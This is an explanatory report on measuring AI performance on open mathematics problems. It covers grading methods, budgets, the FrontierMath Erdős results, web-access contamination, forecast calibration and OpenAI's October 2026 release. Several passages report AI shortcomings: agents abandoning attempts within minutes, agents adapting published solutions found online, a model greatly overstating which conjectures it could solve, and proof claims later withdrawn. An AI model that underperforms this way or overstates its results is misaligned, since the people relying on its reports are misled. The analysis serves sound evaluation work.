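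*QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared expert and LLM grading on easier mathematics. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems at the level of advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs from 0 to 1, and seven LLM judges graded the same proofs.

Several judges were too generous. Their average scores were higher than the experts' by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%, so the experts must have failed at least about a quarter of the proofs it passed.

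Those models are old, and current judges probably do better on textbook mathematics. But QEDBench's judges had an expert-refined marking guide for each problem, which judges of open problems lack. However, QEDBench required its judges to return only a score, with no explanation, which may have made them less careful than OpenProblemBench's judges. The results are good reason to distrust an untested judge, but they don't measure the error rate on open problems.

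Software faults can also produce wrong verdicts. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a paper on AI systems that search for proofs, describes a panel of three LLM judges. Two rejected a proof after finding mistakes in it. The third never reviewed it because of a technical error, which the program recorded as a rejection. The proof was wrong, but the record made the rejection look unanimous, and the same software fault could count against a correct proof.

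### Scoring a solution by its consequences

A model that can't judge a solution directly may still learn from it. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, give a model a hard problem and a proposed solution, then ask it to solve related problems with known answers. The solution's score is the share of these attempts that succeed. With two related problems and 32 attempts at each, 48 correct answers give a score of 48/64, or 75%.

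In one of their examples, the task is to find a number attached to a group of symmetries called *D*₈. A correct solution reduces this to counting certain subsets of the group, called left cells, and gets 11,504. A wrong solution begins the same way but counts a different kind of object and gets 170. The researchers then pose the same question about another group, *E*₇, for which they know the answer. A model that copies the wrong solution's method is likely to make the same mistake there, and a program can catch it by checking against the known answer.

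The researchers tested the method on 70 research-level problems, each with four correct and five incorrect solutions from AI models. A random choice would be correct 44% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B's top choice was correct 67% of the time with ordinary judging and 76% with consequence-based scoring. The chance that it scored a correct solution above a wrong one rose from 71% to 80%. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers repeated the ordinary judging 64 times so that it used as much computation as the new method. For the largest Qwen model, however, the chance of scoring a correct solution above a wrong one rose only from 69% to 71%.

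The method ranks solutions without establishing that any of them is correct, so one will come first even if all are wrong. A flawed solution with a useful idea may help the model more than a correct one with no wider application, such as a single counterexample. The method also needs related problems with known answers, and many open problems may have no known variant that is suitable. The researchers paid about $600 for each package of a problem, its variants and their solutions.

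### The four methods compared

| Method | Problems it admits | False acceptances | False rejections | Cost per new system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean proof | Any that someone can state in Lean | Rare, and mostly due to a statement that misses the intended meaning | Correct arguments that the system can't formalise within its budget | Little for the check, but the system has to write its proof in Lean |
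| Verifier | Those that a checkable object would settle | Very rare for exact checks, possible for numerical matches | Correct answers that the program can't recognise or process in time | Almost nothing once the program exists |
| Expert review | Almost any, if qualified reviewers have time | Errors that the reviewers overlook | Correct arguments that the reviewers can't follow | 20 to 30 reports for ten problems in First Proof |
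| LLM judge | Any with a written solution | Common for some judges in QEDBench, unknown for open problems | Unknown for open problems, and technical faults can add more | 328 model reviews for 82 problems in OpenProblemBench |

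## What a solve rate does and does not show

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models for the launch of FrontierMath Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, solved two. Two other OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none.

Astra disproved Problem 74 for $218 in 15 hours and proved Problem 126 for $247 in 16 hours. Problem 126 concerns the sums of pairs from a set of *n* whole numbers. Astra showed that, for large *n*, the number of different primes dividing these sums exceeds any fixed multiple of log *n*.

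Adamczewski and Bloom dropped any solution that had cost more than $300, which ruled out a third solution, a $405 disproof of Problem 1. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the evaluators' software had charged it at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore recalculated every cost, and found that Astra's failed attempts had really cost $545 to $572 each. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, asks whether a set of *n* whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums must contain a number at least as large as some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

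With a limit of $405 instead of $300, Astra would have scored 4.4% instead of 2.9%. The correction is also imperfect, because Astra could see a display that overstated its remaining budget. When Astra had spent $300, the display showed about $140 left, and Astra might have worked differently with the correct figure.

### How much two solutions can show

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying solve rates reasonably compatible with a result. For 2 problems solved out of 68, it runs from about 0.4% to 10%. For 0 out of 68, it runs from 0% to about 5%, because a model with a true rate of 5% would fail on all 68 problems about 3% of the time. The usual formula for the standard error gives two percentage points for Astra but zero for the other models, as if their rates were known exactly.

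These intervals are calculated as if the 68 problems were a random sample from a larger collection of similar problems. Bloom chose them by hand, so it isn't clear what that collection would be. It is more practical to ask how much Astra's score would change if the evaluators ran the same test again. Their additional attempts with Astra, which had larger budgets and varying software, help answer that.

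| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution that cost less than $300 was to Problem 74 or 126, so a second run at $300 would probably score 2 again, or perhaps 3. The score seems quite repeatable for this list, but it is weak evidence of the solve rate on other problems.

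The repeats also help to compare the models. On the original scores alone, Astra differs from GPT-5.6 Sol on only two problems. This is weak evidence that either model is better, because if they were equally good, both differences would still favour the same model half of the time. The repeats give much better evidence that Astra is stronger on Problems 74 and 126, since it solved both in all ten attempts, while each of the other four models failed on both in its single attempt.

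Small differences in solve rate are easy to overinterpret without repeated runs. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-Max on OpenProblemBench's 82 problems using two different agent programs. According to one LLM judge, it solved seven with OpenCode and five with Claude Code. Three problems were solved only with OpenCode and one only with Claude Code. Four coin tosses would split at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time, so this is no evidence that OpenCode is better.

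### What more attempts and more money buy

Counting any problem that Astra solved at least once raises its total from 2 to 5 of 68. Epoch AI stresses that this isn't a benchmark score, because the budgets varied and Astra had more attempts at some problems than at others. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three. Comparing Astra's best result over several attempts with another model's single attempt would be unfair to the other model.

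The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each of its two solutions. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Of the other 63 conjectures, Astra attempted 56 between two and five times each, 172 attempts in total, and solved none. Astra may still be able to solve some of them, since a problem it could solve a third of the time would remain unsolved after three attempts 30% of the time.

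On easier problems, spending more has a steadier effect. *OEIS Open* finds that solve rates rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending per conjecture. On that trend, increasing the limit from $200 to $2,000 would raise a score from 44% to about 54%.

Costs per solution can also mislead, because they may leave out failed attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 spent an average of $10 on each OEIS conjecture it solved, but it solved only 147 of 492, with a limit of $50 per attempt. If every failed attempt reached the limit, the total was about $18,700, or $127 per solution. The $127 figure is the one to compare with Astra's $10,000, which includes failures.

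The Lean agent described in *h1*, a simple system from Meta, and the rival systems it is compared with all report the share of problems they solved in a single attempt, but an attempt can involve very different amounts of work. *h1* notes that one rival allows up to 16 revisions of its proof plan per attempt, while another allows 50 rounds of work. Some of the Meta agent's own successful attempts took as many as 1,123 rounds or 95 hours. A dollar limit is easier to compare, provided the report gives the prices.

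An agent may also stop before using its whole budget. Yao and colleagues gave agents three hours for each of the 40 recently solved problems in HQ-50, without access to the literature or the web. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the two GPT models ended most attempts within minutes. When the software showed agents the remaining time and made them continue, GPT-6.1 Sol's total rose from two to seven and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from zero to four, so low scores in the original setting partly reflected a tendency to give up.

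### Why the percentages don't share a scale

The table gives the main results on open problems for which Lean checked the proofs. The last column again treats each set as a random sample of similar problems.

| Problems | System | Solved | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős, $300 | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 | 2.9% | 0.4–10% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, $300 | Each of the other four models | 0 of 68 | 0% | 0–5% |
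| Erdős statements in Formal Conjectures | Google DeepMind's agent | 9 of 353 | 2.5% | 1.2–4.8% |
| Open statements in Formal Conjectures | h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 236 | 3.4% | 1.5–6.6% |
| OEIS conjectures | Google DeepMind's agent | 44 of 492 | 9% | 7–12% |
| OEIS conjectures, $50 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 of 492 | 30% | 26–34% |
| Random 100 of the OEIS conjectures, $200 | Claude Fable 5 | 44 of 100 | 44% | 34–54% |

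Astra's 2.9% solve rate is not directly comparable to the 2.5% for Google DeepMind's agent, because the agent's list included easier variants, while Bloom had picked Astra's problems for their difficulty and interest.

Tsoukalas and colleagues stopped the agent after 3,000 working sessions on a problem. They then tried a much simpler agent on the nine statements that the full agent had solved. It solved them all, though it cost more on the harder ones. They didn't report running it on the other 344, so we don't know its solve rate. It might have solved some statements that the full agent missed.

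The full agent also did much worse on the OEIS conjectures than the general-purpose models in *OEIS Open*, even though those models had only a few basic tools. The agent solved 9%, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 30%, GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%, all at a similar cost per solved conjecture. This suggests that the agent's elaborate search gave it little advantage, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were also two to three months newer than the model the agent used.

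There is reason to expect high scores on these conjectures, because Google DeepMind's team had asked Gemini to choose problems that weren't famous and were good candidates for automated proving. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, so many may yield to similar methods, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the intervals show. Scores also depend on small details of the checking, and Claude Opus 4.8's total falls from 147 to 144 with a different proof checker.

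Following one model across several tests shows how much its score depends on the test. The results below are all for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Problems | Result | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 0 of 68 | A Lean proof or disproof for at most $300 |
| Open statements in Formal Conjectures | 8 of 236 (3%) | A Lean proof, using the h1 agent |
| OpenProblemBench | 5 to 7 of 82 (6–9%) | A "solved" verdict from an LLM judge |
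| Random recent conjectures | 82 of 200 (41%) | The model's own claim of a proof or counterexample |
| Random 100 of the OEIS conjectures | 43 of 100 | A Lean proof or disproof for at most $200 |
| Solved problems in Formal Conjectures | 78 of 100 | A Lean proof of a known result, using the h1 agent |

The model scored anywhere from 0% to 78% with no change in its ability. Most of the difference comes from the choice of problems, but the budgets, software and definitions of success also varied.

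*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) took its random conjectures from 200 recent mathematics papers, one from each. The conjectures went first to GPT-5.6 Sol, and those it left unresolved went to two stronger models in turn. The three models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs, covering 62.5% of the conjectures. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each answer and passed 84% of them, which lowers the share to about 53%. No experts checked the answers.

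Random sampling makes this study a better guide to ordinary conjectures than Bloom's list. But the reviewers, also language models, classified roughly 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning examples a specialist would routinely try. One was the trivial group, which has a single element, and another was a graph with a single point, cases that the mathematicians who posed the conjectures probably meant to exclude. Jenne and colleagues sensibly present the results as a study of what the models produce, not as a solve rate.

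A Lean check alone doesn't remove this difficulty. In its run on the 236 open statements, h1 also disproved several that were wrongly written, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked one of its conditions. Counting every accepted proof would have credited h1 with refuting the Poincaré conjecture, which has been proved. *h1* reports these cases separately from the eight problems the system settled.

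Li and colleagues report that Astra scored highest on OpenProblemBench, with an average of 14.0% across four LLM judges. The judges credited it with solving 15, 13, 9 and 9 of the 82 problems, and all four agreed on only eight of these. Astra's score therefore ranges from 11% to 18% depending on the judge.

Other benchmarks don't ask for a full proof. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* asks for a rule that explains the coefficients of certain polynomials. A program checks the rule on a finite range of cases, and then an LLM judge and a mathematician assess whether it is a natural explanation. Such a rule is valuable even without a proof that it always works, but a problem "solved" this way could still be an open conjecture by the standard of FrontierMath Erdős.

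Comparing models on the same test is safer. Mistranslated OEIS statements, for example, probably raise every model's score without favouring one much over another. But a test can separate some models and not others. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44 and 43 on the random OEIS set, and both scored 0 on FrontierMath Erdős, so neither result shows which is better at mathematics.

### When a solution counts as the AI's

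A controlled run allows no human help, so the AI clearly produced any solution that results. FrontierMath: Open Problems also records solutions from outside such runs, and for those its maintainers have to decide how much credit the AI deserves.

On 11 August 2026, Epoch AI marked the problem about the symmetry group M₂₃ as solved by humans, although the team had used AI. Its rule was to credit AI only if AI had unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and one team member had said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions. A day later, Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix of size 668.

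On 16 September, Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was instrumental but didn't work autonomously. It had seen several cases in which people directed AI closely but probably couldn't have succeeded without it. For analyses with only two categories, Epoch AI suggests counting these as AI solutions. The label describes such collaborations better, but a count of AI solutions can now rise because the rules changed.

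The benchmark is best read as a record of which problems have been solved and by whom. Its website stopped displaying failed AI attempts in June, so readers can't calculate a solve rate from the solved problems it lists. OpenAI is also the only organisation that has bought access to the verifiers, so other developers can't use them to test their models' answers as they work.

### What access to the web changes

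Yao and colleagues tested seven agents on the 40 recently solved problems under three levels of access. "Closed-book" agents couldn't search. With "frozen retrieval", agents could search only material published before 6 January 2026, before any of the solutions appeared. With the live web, agents could look up the solutions.

| Access | Problems solved, agents free to stop | Problems solved, agents made to continue |
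|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 0 to 3 of 40 | 0 to 7 of 40 |
| Frozen retrieval | 0 to 3 of 40 | 0 to 5 of 40 |
| Live web | 1 to 15 of 40 | 2 to 27 of 40 |

GPT-6.1 Sol had the best live-web result, solving 27 of 40 problems, compared with seven without any web access. Across all live-web runs, agents produced 181 correct solutions, and in 167 of these cases they had opened a page containing a known solution. Often there was already a Lean proof they could adapt.

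Agents solved Erdős Problem 152 in none of 28 attempts without the live web and in 11 of 14 attempts with it. In each of those 11, the agent had first opened the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to a Lean proof by Google DeepMind's agent. The attempts with the live web are a useful test of finding and adapting a proof, but they provide little evidence about whether a model could have discovered one.

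Older literature seems to help much less. Frozen retrieval beat closed-book access in only two of 14 comparisons and did worse in four. *OEIS Open* found no improvement when it gave models a library of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. On OpenProblemBench, Qwen3.8-Max still solved five problems when given web access, though it made substantial partial progress on more of the others. These results suggest that web access raises a score mainly when a solution is already online.

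The closed-book results also depend heavily on a few problems. Across the closed-book and frozen-retrieval runs, agents produced 53 correct solutions to eight problems. Three problems accounted for 44 of those solutions, and people had solved all three with short constructions. Replacing those three problems would have sharply reduced most agents' scores.

### What happens as problems are solved

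By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős had solutions, many from OpenAI's October release. These solutions affect later tests.

New models may learn the solutions in training. A model that had memorised the 17 solutions and could solve nothing else would score 25%, more than eight times Astra's score. Epoch AI reported that this hadn't become a problem by the end of October, because the latest published training cutoff among the models it had tested was June 2026.

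For later models, Epoch AI proposes removing problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. If a model's training data ended in November, at most 51 problems would remain. The smaller set makes the results less certain. A score of zero would be compatible with a true solve rate of up to 7%, versus 5% for the full list.

Removing solved problems also tends to leave harder ones. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 problems in a set of 68 and no chance on the other 48. It should solve about ten, or 15%. If the evaluators remove those ten and run the same model again, its score should fall to about 9%, or five of the remaining 58, even though its ability hasn't changed.

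Removing solved problems also puts older models at a disadvantage. Astra's two solutions are among the 17 removed, so its score on the remaining 51 problems is zero. The same will happen to any model whose solutions are published before the next model's cutoff. If a new model solved 2 of the 51, it would appear to beat Astra 2 to 0, even though Astra solved two problems on the original list. Running Astra again would help only partly, because it has already failed to solve the remaining problems. A fairer comparison would use open problems that neither model had attempted.

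Epoch AI argues that failures will remain informative even after solutions become public. If a new model can't solve a problem that an older one solved, the new model is presumably weaker in some respect. This argument is convincing for Problem 74, which Astra solved in all six attempts. It is much less convincing for Problem 548, which Astra solved in only one of three attempts, because another model's single failure could easily be bad luck.

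A model may also have an unfair advantage if its developer's earlier systems solved some of the problems. Yao and colleagues exclude these problems from their "clean" results, along with any solved before the model's cutoff. This leaves 15 of the 40 problems for GPT-6.1 Sol, since OpenAI's models had produced 21 of the solutions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has a September cutoff, is left with five.

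GPT-6.1 Sol's closed-book score then changes from 7 of 40 (18%) to 4 of 15 (27%). With only 15 clean problems, the model's true rate on them could be anywhere from 8% to 55%, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that it did better on them. The clean score is fairer but much less precise, and evaluators will face this trade-off more often as AI systems solve more of the available problems.

### A checklist for reading a solve rate

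- **Problem list.** Did the evaluator fix the list before the first run and report every failure? How did it count variants, parts of problems and any problems it later removed?
- **Attempts.** Did each system have one attempt, or did a problem count if any of several attempts succeeded? Did every system have the same number?
- **Budget.** How much could each attempt spend, and how much did it actually spend? Does the cost per solution include the failures?
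- **Access.** Could the system use the live web, older papers or human help? If it had web access, did it open a page with a published solution?
- **Grader.** Did Lean, a verifier, experts or LLM judges accept the solutions? Did anyone check that the solved statements matched the intended problems?
- **Date.** When were the problems last known to be open, and when did the model's training data end?

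Readers can't answer any of these questions from Astra's "3%" alone, but one sentence can cover most of them: GPT-6 Astra solved two of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, with Lean-checked proofs, in one attempt per conjecture at up to $300, without web access or human help.

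## Model opinion compared with what was proved

Researchers can ask a language model how important an open problem is, how hard it is, or how likely AI is to solve it. AI systems settled enough problems in 2026 that we can now compare some of these opinions with what happened.

Suppose four LLM judges each give a conjecture a 30% chance of being solved within a year, specialists give it about the same chance, and an AI system then produces a proof. The judges agree with each other and with the specialists, but that doesn't show that 30% was a good estimate. To test the estimate, we would need to take many problems with the same forecast and check whether about 30% of them were solved within a year. The forecasts also don't show whether the proof is correct, which a proof checker or a referee would have to determine.

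How far anyone can test an opinion depends on what it is about.

| Opinion about | Do judges agree with each other? | Do they agree with experts? | Do they match what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Testable | Testable, but experts disagree too | Barely testable, since the consequences can take decades to appear |
| Difficulty | Testable | Testable | Testable only for a particular group of solvers, once some of them succeed |
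| Chance of being solved | Testable | Testable | Testable once the deadline has passed |

Expert opinion is the best available standard for importance. A researcher could have LLM judges compare Epoch AI's open problems in pairs and count how often the verdicts match its four tiers. But even a perfect match would mainly show agreement with a small editorial board. Bloom says in Epoch AI's commentary that the board members' tastes differ widely.

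*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measures a problem's difficulty as the share of a chosen group of models that get it wrong, and stresses that the result depends on the group. In the first run of FrontierMath Erdős, four of the five models failed on Problem 74, so its difficulty for that group was 0.8. For a group of five copies of GPT-6 Astra, which solved it every time, its difficulty would be about 0. All five models failed on 66 of the 68 conjectures, so those 66 all have a difficulty of exactly 1, and the measure can't distinguish one that will be settled next month from one that will stay open for another century.

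### Scoring forecasts

The chance of being solved is the easiest of the three to test. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each problem *i*, let *p*ᵢ be the stated chance of a solution, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if somebody solves the problem by the deadline and 0 otherwise. Then:

Brier score = average of (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

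Forecasts are calibrated if the stated chances match the frequencies, but calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Suppose AI systems solve 5 of 100 problems, and four forecasters had made these predictions:

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every problem | Yes | 0.048 |
| 40% for ten favourites, four of which are solved, and 1.1% for the other 90, one of which is solved | Yes | 0.034 |
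| 90% for the same ten favourites, and 1.1% for the other 90 | No | 0.059 |
| 0% for every problem | No | 0.050 |

The forecaster who gave every problem a 5% chance was perfectly calibrated, but that forecast didn't help identify which five would be solved. The forecaster who gave ten favourites a 40% chance was also calibrated, and those ten included four of the five solved problems.

The forecaster who gave the same ten favourites 90% chose just as well, yet has the worst score in the table. That is because the Brier score combines two different qualities:

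Brier score = calibration error − resolution + *b*(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the share of all problems solved. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated chance and the share solved among the problems given that chance. Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and *b*, so it is high when the forecasts separate problems likely to be solved from unlikely ones. Both forecasters with favourites have a resolution of 0.014, but the overconfident one also has a calibration error of 0.025, which outweighs its resolution.

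A low Brier score isn't impressive on its own when few problems are solved. The forecaster who ruled out every solution scored 0.050, almost as good a score as that of the calibrated forecaster who said 5% throughout. A fair report therefore compares a forecaster with someone who knew only the overall solution rate. It also needs plenty of solved problems, because a few outcomes can change the ranking. If two of the ten favourites had been solved instead of four, and three of the other 90, the 40% forecaster would have scored 0.049, slightly worse than the 5% forecaster.

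### A model's forecasts of its own success

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) tests forecasts of this kind. On 12 August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved spaces using differential equations. Half were little known and half moderately well known. The list was limited to conjectures the model estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, which ruled out the most famous problems. Its estimates were all between 50% and 99%.

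Eight of the 100 problems had already been solved. The model produced answers to 11 of the other 92, but some of those answers relied on faulty wording. One problem statement, for example, left out a technical condition, so the model could answer the question as written without solving the intended one. The main analysis keeps 87 clearly stated problems.

Since every forecast was at least 50%, a calibrated model would have solved about 44 or more of the 87. This one solved at most 11, so it was overconfident by a factor of about four or more. Its Brier score can't be better than 76 × 0.25 / 87, or 0.22, because there were at least 76 failures and each adds at least 0.5² = 0.25 to the total. A forecaster who knew only that 11 of the 87 would be solved, and gave each a 12.6% chance, would have scored 0.11.

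The way the model chose the problems probably explains part of this. Even if its estimates are right on average, some will be too high and others too low by chance. The problems with the highest estimates will tend to be those it overrated, so fewer of them will be solved than it forecast. A fairer test would ask for forecasts on a list that someone else had fixed, such as Bloom's 68 conjectures. The forecasts also depend on how long the model may work on each problem, though more time alone seems unlikely to have quadrupled the number of solutions.

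AI developers can also be overconfident about finished proofs. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in the first round of First Proof. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, after expert feedback the company thought at least five were likely correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong. Here experts could check the company's opinion by reading the proof.

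Mathematicians had expectations too, but most of those on record are informal. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses to OpenAI's October release. Xiaolei Wu, who works in group theory, had expected something like it to come about a year later. Tim Santens had thought of one of the results, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". Nobody can score remarks like these as forecasts, because they were made after the release and don't include probabilities.

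Epoch AI's contributors estimated how likely their problems were to be solvable, but those estimates are hard to score because a problem that stays unsolved for years may still be solvable.

### Ranking problems by difficulty

*Estimating problem difficulty without ground truth using Large Language Model comparisons* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2025) uses pairwise comparisons and Bradley–Terry scores to rank problems by difficulty instead of importance. The method needs no answer key and is partly intended for problems that neither people nor AI can solve yet.

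In a sample of 1,876, the scores had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human difficulty labels, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Adding 10% noise lowered the correlation by less than 6%, so a correlation of 0.80 would have stayed above 0.75.

This is good evidence that model comparisons can reproduce human difficulty labels. Asking a model for the labels directly can work much worse. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (Tabib and Deedar, 2025) tested GPT-4o on labelling 1,825 LeetCode programming exercises as easy, medium or hard. GPT-4o was right 37.75% of the time, barely better than guessing at random. A much simpler program trained on features of the exercises was right 86% of the time, but it isn't an option for open problems because it learned from labelled examples. GPT-4o is an old model, and exercises differ from research problems, but the contrast between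 comparing and labelling fits the earlier finding that models compare research papers better than they rate them.

Ballon and colleagues' result may not carry over to unsolved problems. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that human labels mainly reflect what is hard for people, which may not be what is hard for current models. A judge whose ratings matched human opinion perfectly would probably have rated Erdős Problem 1196 as hard, but ChatGPT solved it in just over 80 minutes.

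Open problems also tend to be hard, so they probably cover a narrower range of difficulty than a typical labelled set. Telling a school exercise from a research problem is easier than ranking two research problems by difficulty. If a judge's errors stayed the same size but the problems had only a quarter of the original spread in difficulty, a correlation of 0.80 would fall to about 0.32, by the standard formula for range restriction.

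The noise test is reassuring only about random errors. If one verdict in ten flips at random, a problem that should win 90% of its comparisons wins 82%, and one that should win 70% wins 66%. The gap shrinks but the order stays the same. A bias towards rating famous problems as hard, however, would change the order.

The solutions published in October would allow a direct test of a model's opinions about difficulty. By 29 October, 17 problems on Bloom's list were solved and 51 were unsolved, which gives 867 pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem. A researcher could ask a model trained before any of the solutions appeared which problem in each pair is harder, and count how often it picks the unsolved one. Guessing would be right half of the time. The result would be less precise than 867 independent comparisons would give, because the pairs come from only 68 problems, but it would test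 the model against what was difficult for the solvers of 2026 rather than against human labels.

### Rating conjectures before trying them

OpenConjecture is a dataset of unproved conjectures taken from new mathematics papers. Its first release contained 890, from papers posted online between 2 February and 17 March 2026. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated how interesting and how tractable each conjecture was. The tractability scale ranged from conjectures that an expert could settle in an afternoon to those that would need a fundamentally new idea.

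A stronger model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, then tried the 20 conjectures with the highest tractability ratings. It claimed to have proved two and found counterexamples to four others. The dataset's creators had an AI coding agent write six of the attempts in Lean, and four of the files compiled. For one of the other two, the agent appeared to find a mistake in the original argument. The creators weren't experts in the relevant fields and didn't independently check the proofs or the Lean versions, so even the four that compiled may not settle the intended conjectures.

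Nobody tried the conjectures with low tractability ratings, so the success rate of up to 30% among the top-rated ones doesn't show that the ratings predict success. If GPT-5.4 had also tried the 20 lowest-rated conjectures and settled none, that would have been fairly strong evidence for the ratings, because all six successes would fall among the top 20 by luck only about 1% of the time. If it had settled three of them, the evidence would have been weak, because luck alone would produce at least that large a lead nearly a quarter of the time.

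For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol claimed to settle 41% of Jenne and colleagues' randomly chosen conjectures, so the 30% rate can't be assumed to be better than random choice would give. The higher rate doesn't show that the ratings were worthless, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol was a newer model.

The attempts are even less useful for checking the ratings of interest, since a counterexample is equally valid whether the conjecture is dull or exciting. GPT-5-mini tended to rate conjectures in representation theory as interesting and tractable, and those in algebraic topology as interesting but intractable. The creators say they can't tell whether this reflects the conjectures or the model's biases.

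### What OpenAI's October release contains

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 provides far more outcomes than any of these studies. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), it consists of 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI sorted into 372 groups. The figure of 372 problems counts these groups, each of which can contain several papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 73 papers in 40 theoretical computer science groups.

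The table combines OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 problems attempted with the percentages that Leech and colleagues reported four days after the release. It treats the Lean percentage, like the others, as a share of the 372 problems.

| Type of result | Share of the 372 | Problems | Share of the 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any result | 100% | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution, by OpenAI's count | 63% | about 234 | 5.9% |
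| Special cases solved | 27% | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Other progress | 10% | about 37 | 0.9% |
| Full or partial result with a complete Lean proof | 42% | about 156 | 3.9% |

The strictest figure would be the number of full solutions with a Lean proof, but these percentages only narrow it to a range. It would be 156 if every Lean proof belonged to a full solution, and about 19 if as many as possible belonged to partial results. Lean-checked full solutions therefore make up between 0.5% and 3.9% of the problems attempted. Readers can work out the exact number from OpenAI's repository, which lists the results individually.

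When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems, and Xena later found that some of the statements weren't their paper's main theorem. The results without Lean proofs may well be correct, but OpenAI warned that some of them "could have issues".

The sign error behind the three withdrawals was one such issue, and it came to light within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Leech and colleagues note that the release's solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, also relies on two other new and unconfirmed results from the release.

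Even if the three withdrawn manuscripts had been the only results on three separate problems, removing them would lower the success rate only from 9.3% to 9.2%. But the withdrawals aren't a good guide to how many errors remain, because a sign error that someone finds within a day is probably one of the easier errors to find. Henry Wilton, one of the mathematicians quoted in Proofs and Prompts, expects that it will take months to check and digest all the proofs.

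### How the 4,000 problems were chosen

Wilton also objects that OpenAI hasn't explained how it selected the problems or how often its attempts failed. The figure of 4,000 implies an overall failure rate of about 91%, but without a list of the failures, nobody can tell whether the model did badly in some fields, or whether it failed mostly on very hard problems or on obscure ones.

The choice of problems can greatly change the success rate. Leech and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI announcement with a success rate of 45%, nearly five times the later rate. The earlier problems may have been easier or more carefully chosen, and the two announcements may have counted success differently, so the lower rate doesn't show that the model got worse.

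The attempts also differed in method. Most results came from a single prompt. The best-known one, the partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis that surprised Santens, didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues assume it took far more computing time. If OpenAI generally used more computing time on famous problems, that alone would raise its success rate on them.

We don't need AI judges to tell that the release includes important problems. Wu says the group theory section covered almost all the major open problems in the field, and Wilton names three problems that matter to him and says there are at least ten more. However, Wu also mentions experts who were still saying that the problems solved in their own fields weren't so important.

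### What "90 of the top 500" means

The 90 problems that Leech and colleagues counted among OpenAI's apparent proofs make up 18% of the ProofAtlas top 500.

Even matching the results to the list requires some judgement. One of OpenAI's results is that five colours aren't enough in the Hadwiger–Nelson problem about colouring the plane, which leaves 6 or 7 as the answer. This is a major advance, but it doesn't fully solve the ProofAtlas entry, which asks for the exact number. In FrontierMath Erdős, the same theorem would settle one of the problem's three conjectures. One result can also match more than one entry. OpenAI has a single group on showing that algorithms with very little memory don't need randomness, while ProofAtlas has two entries on this.

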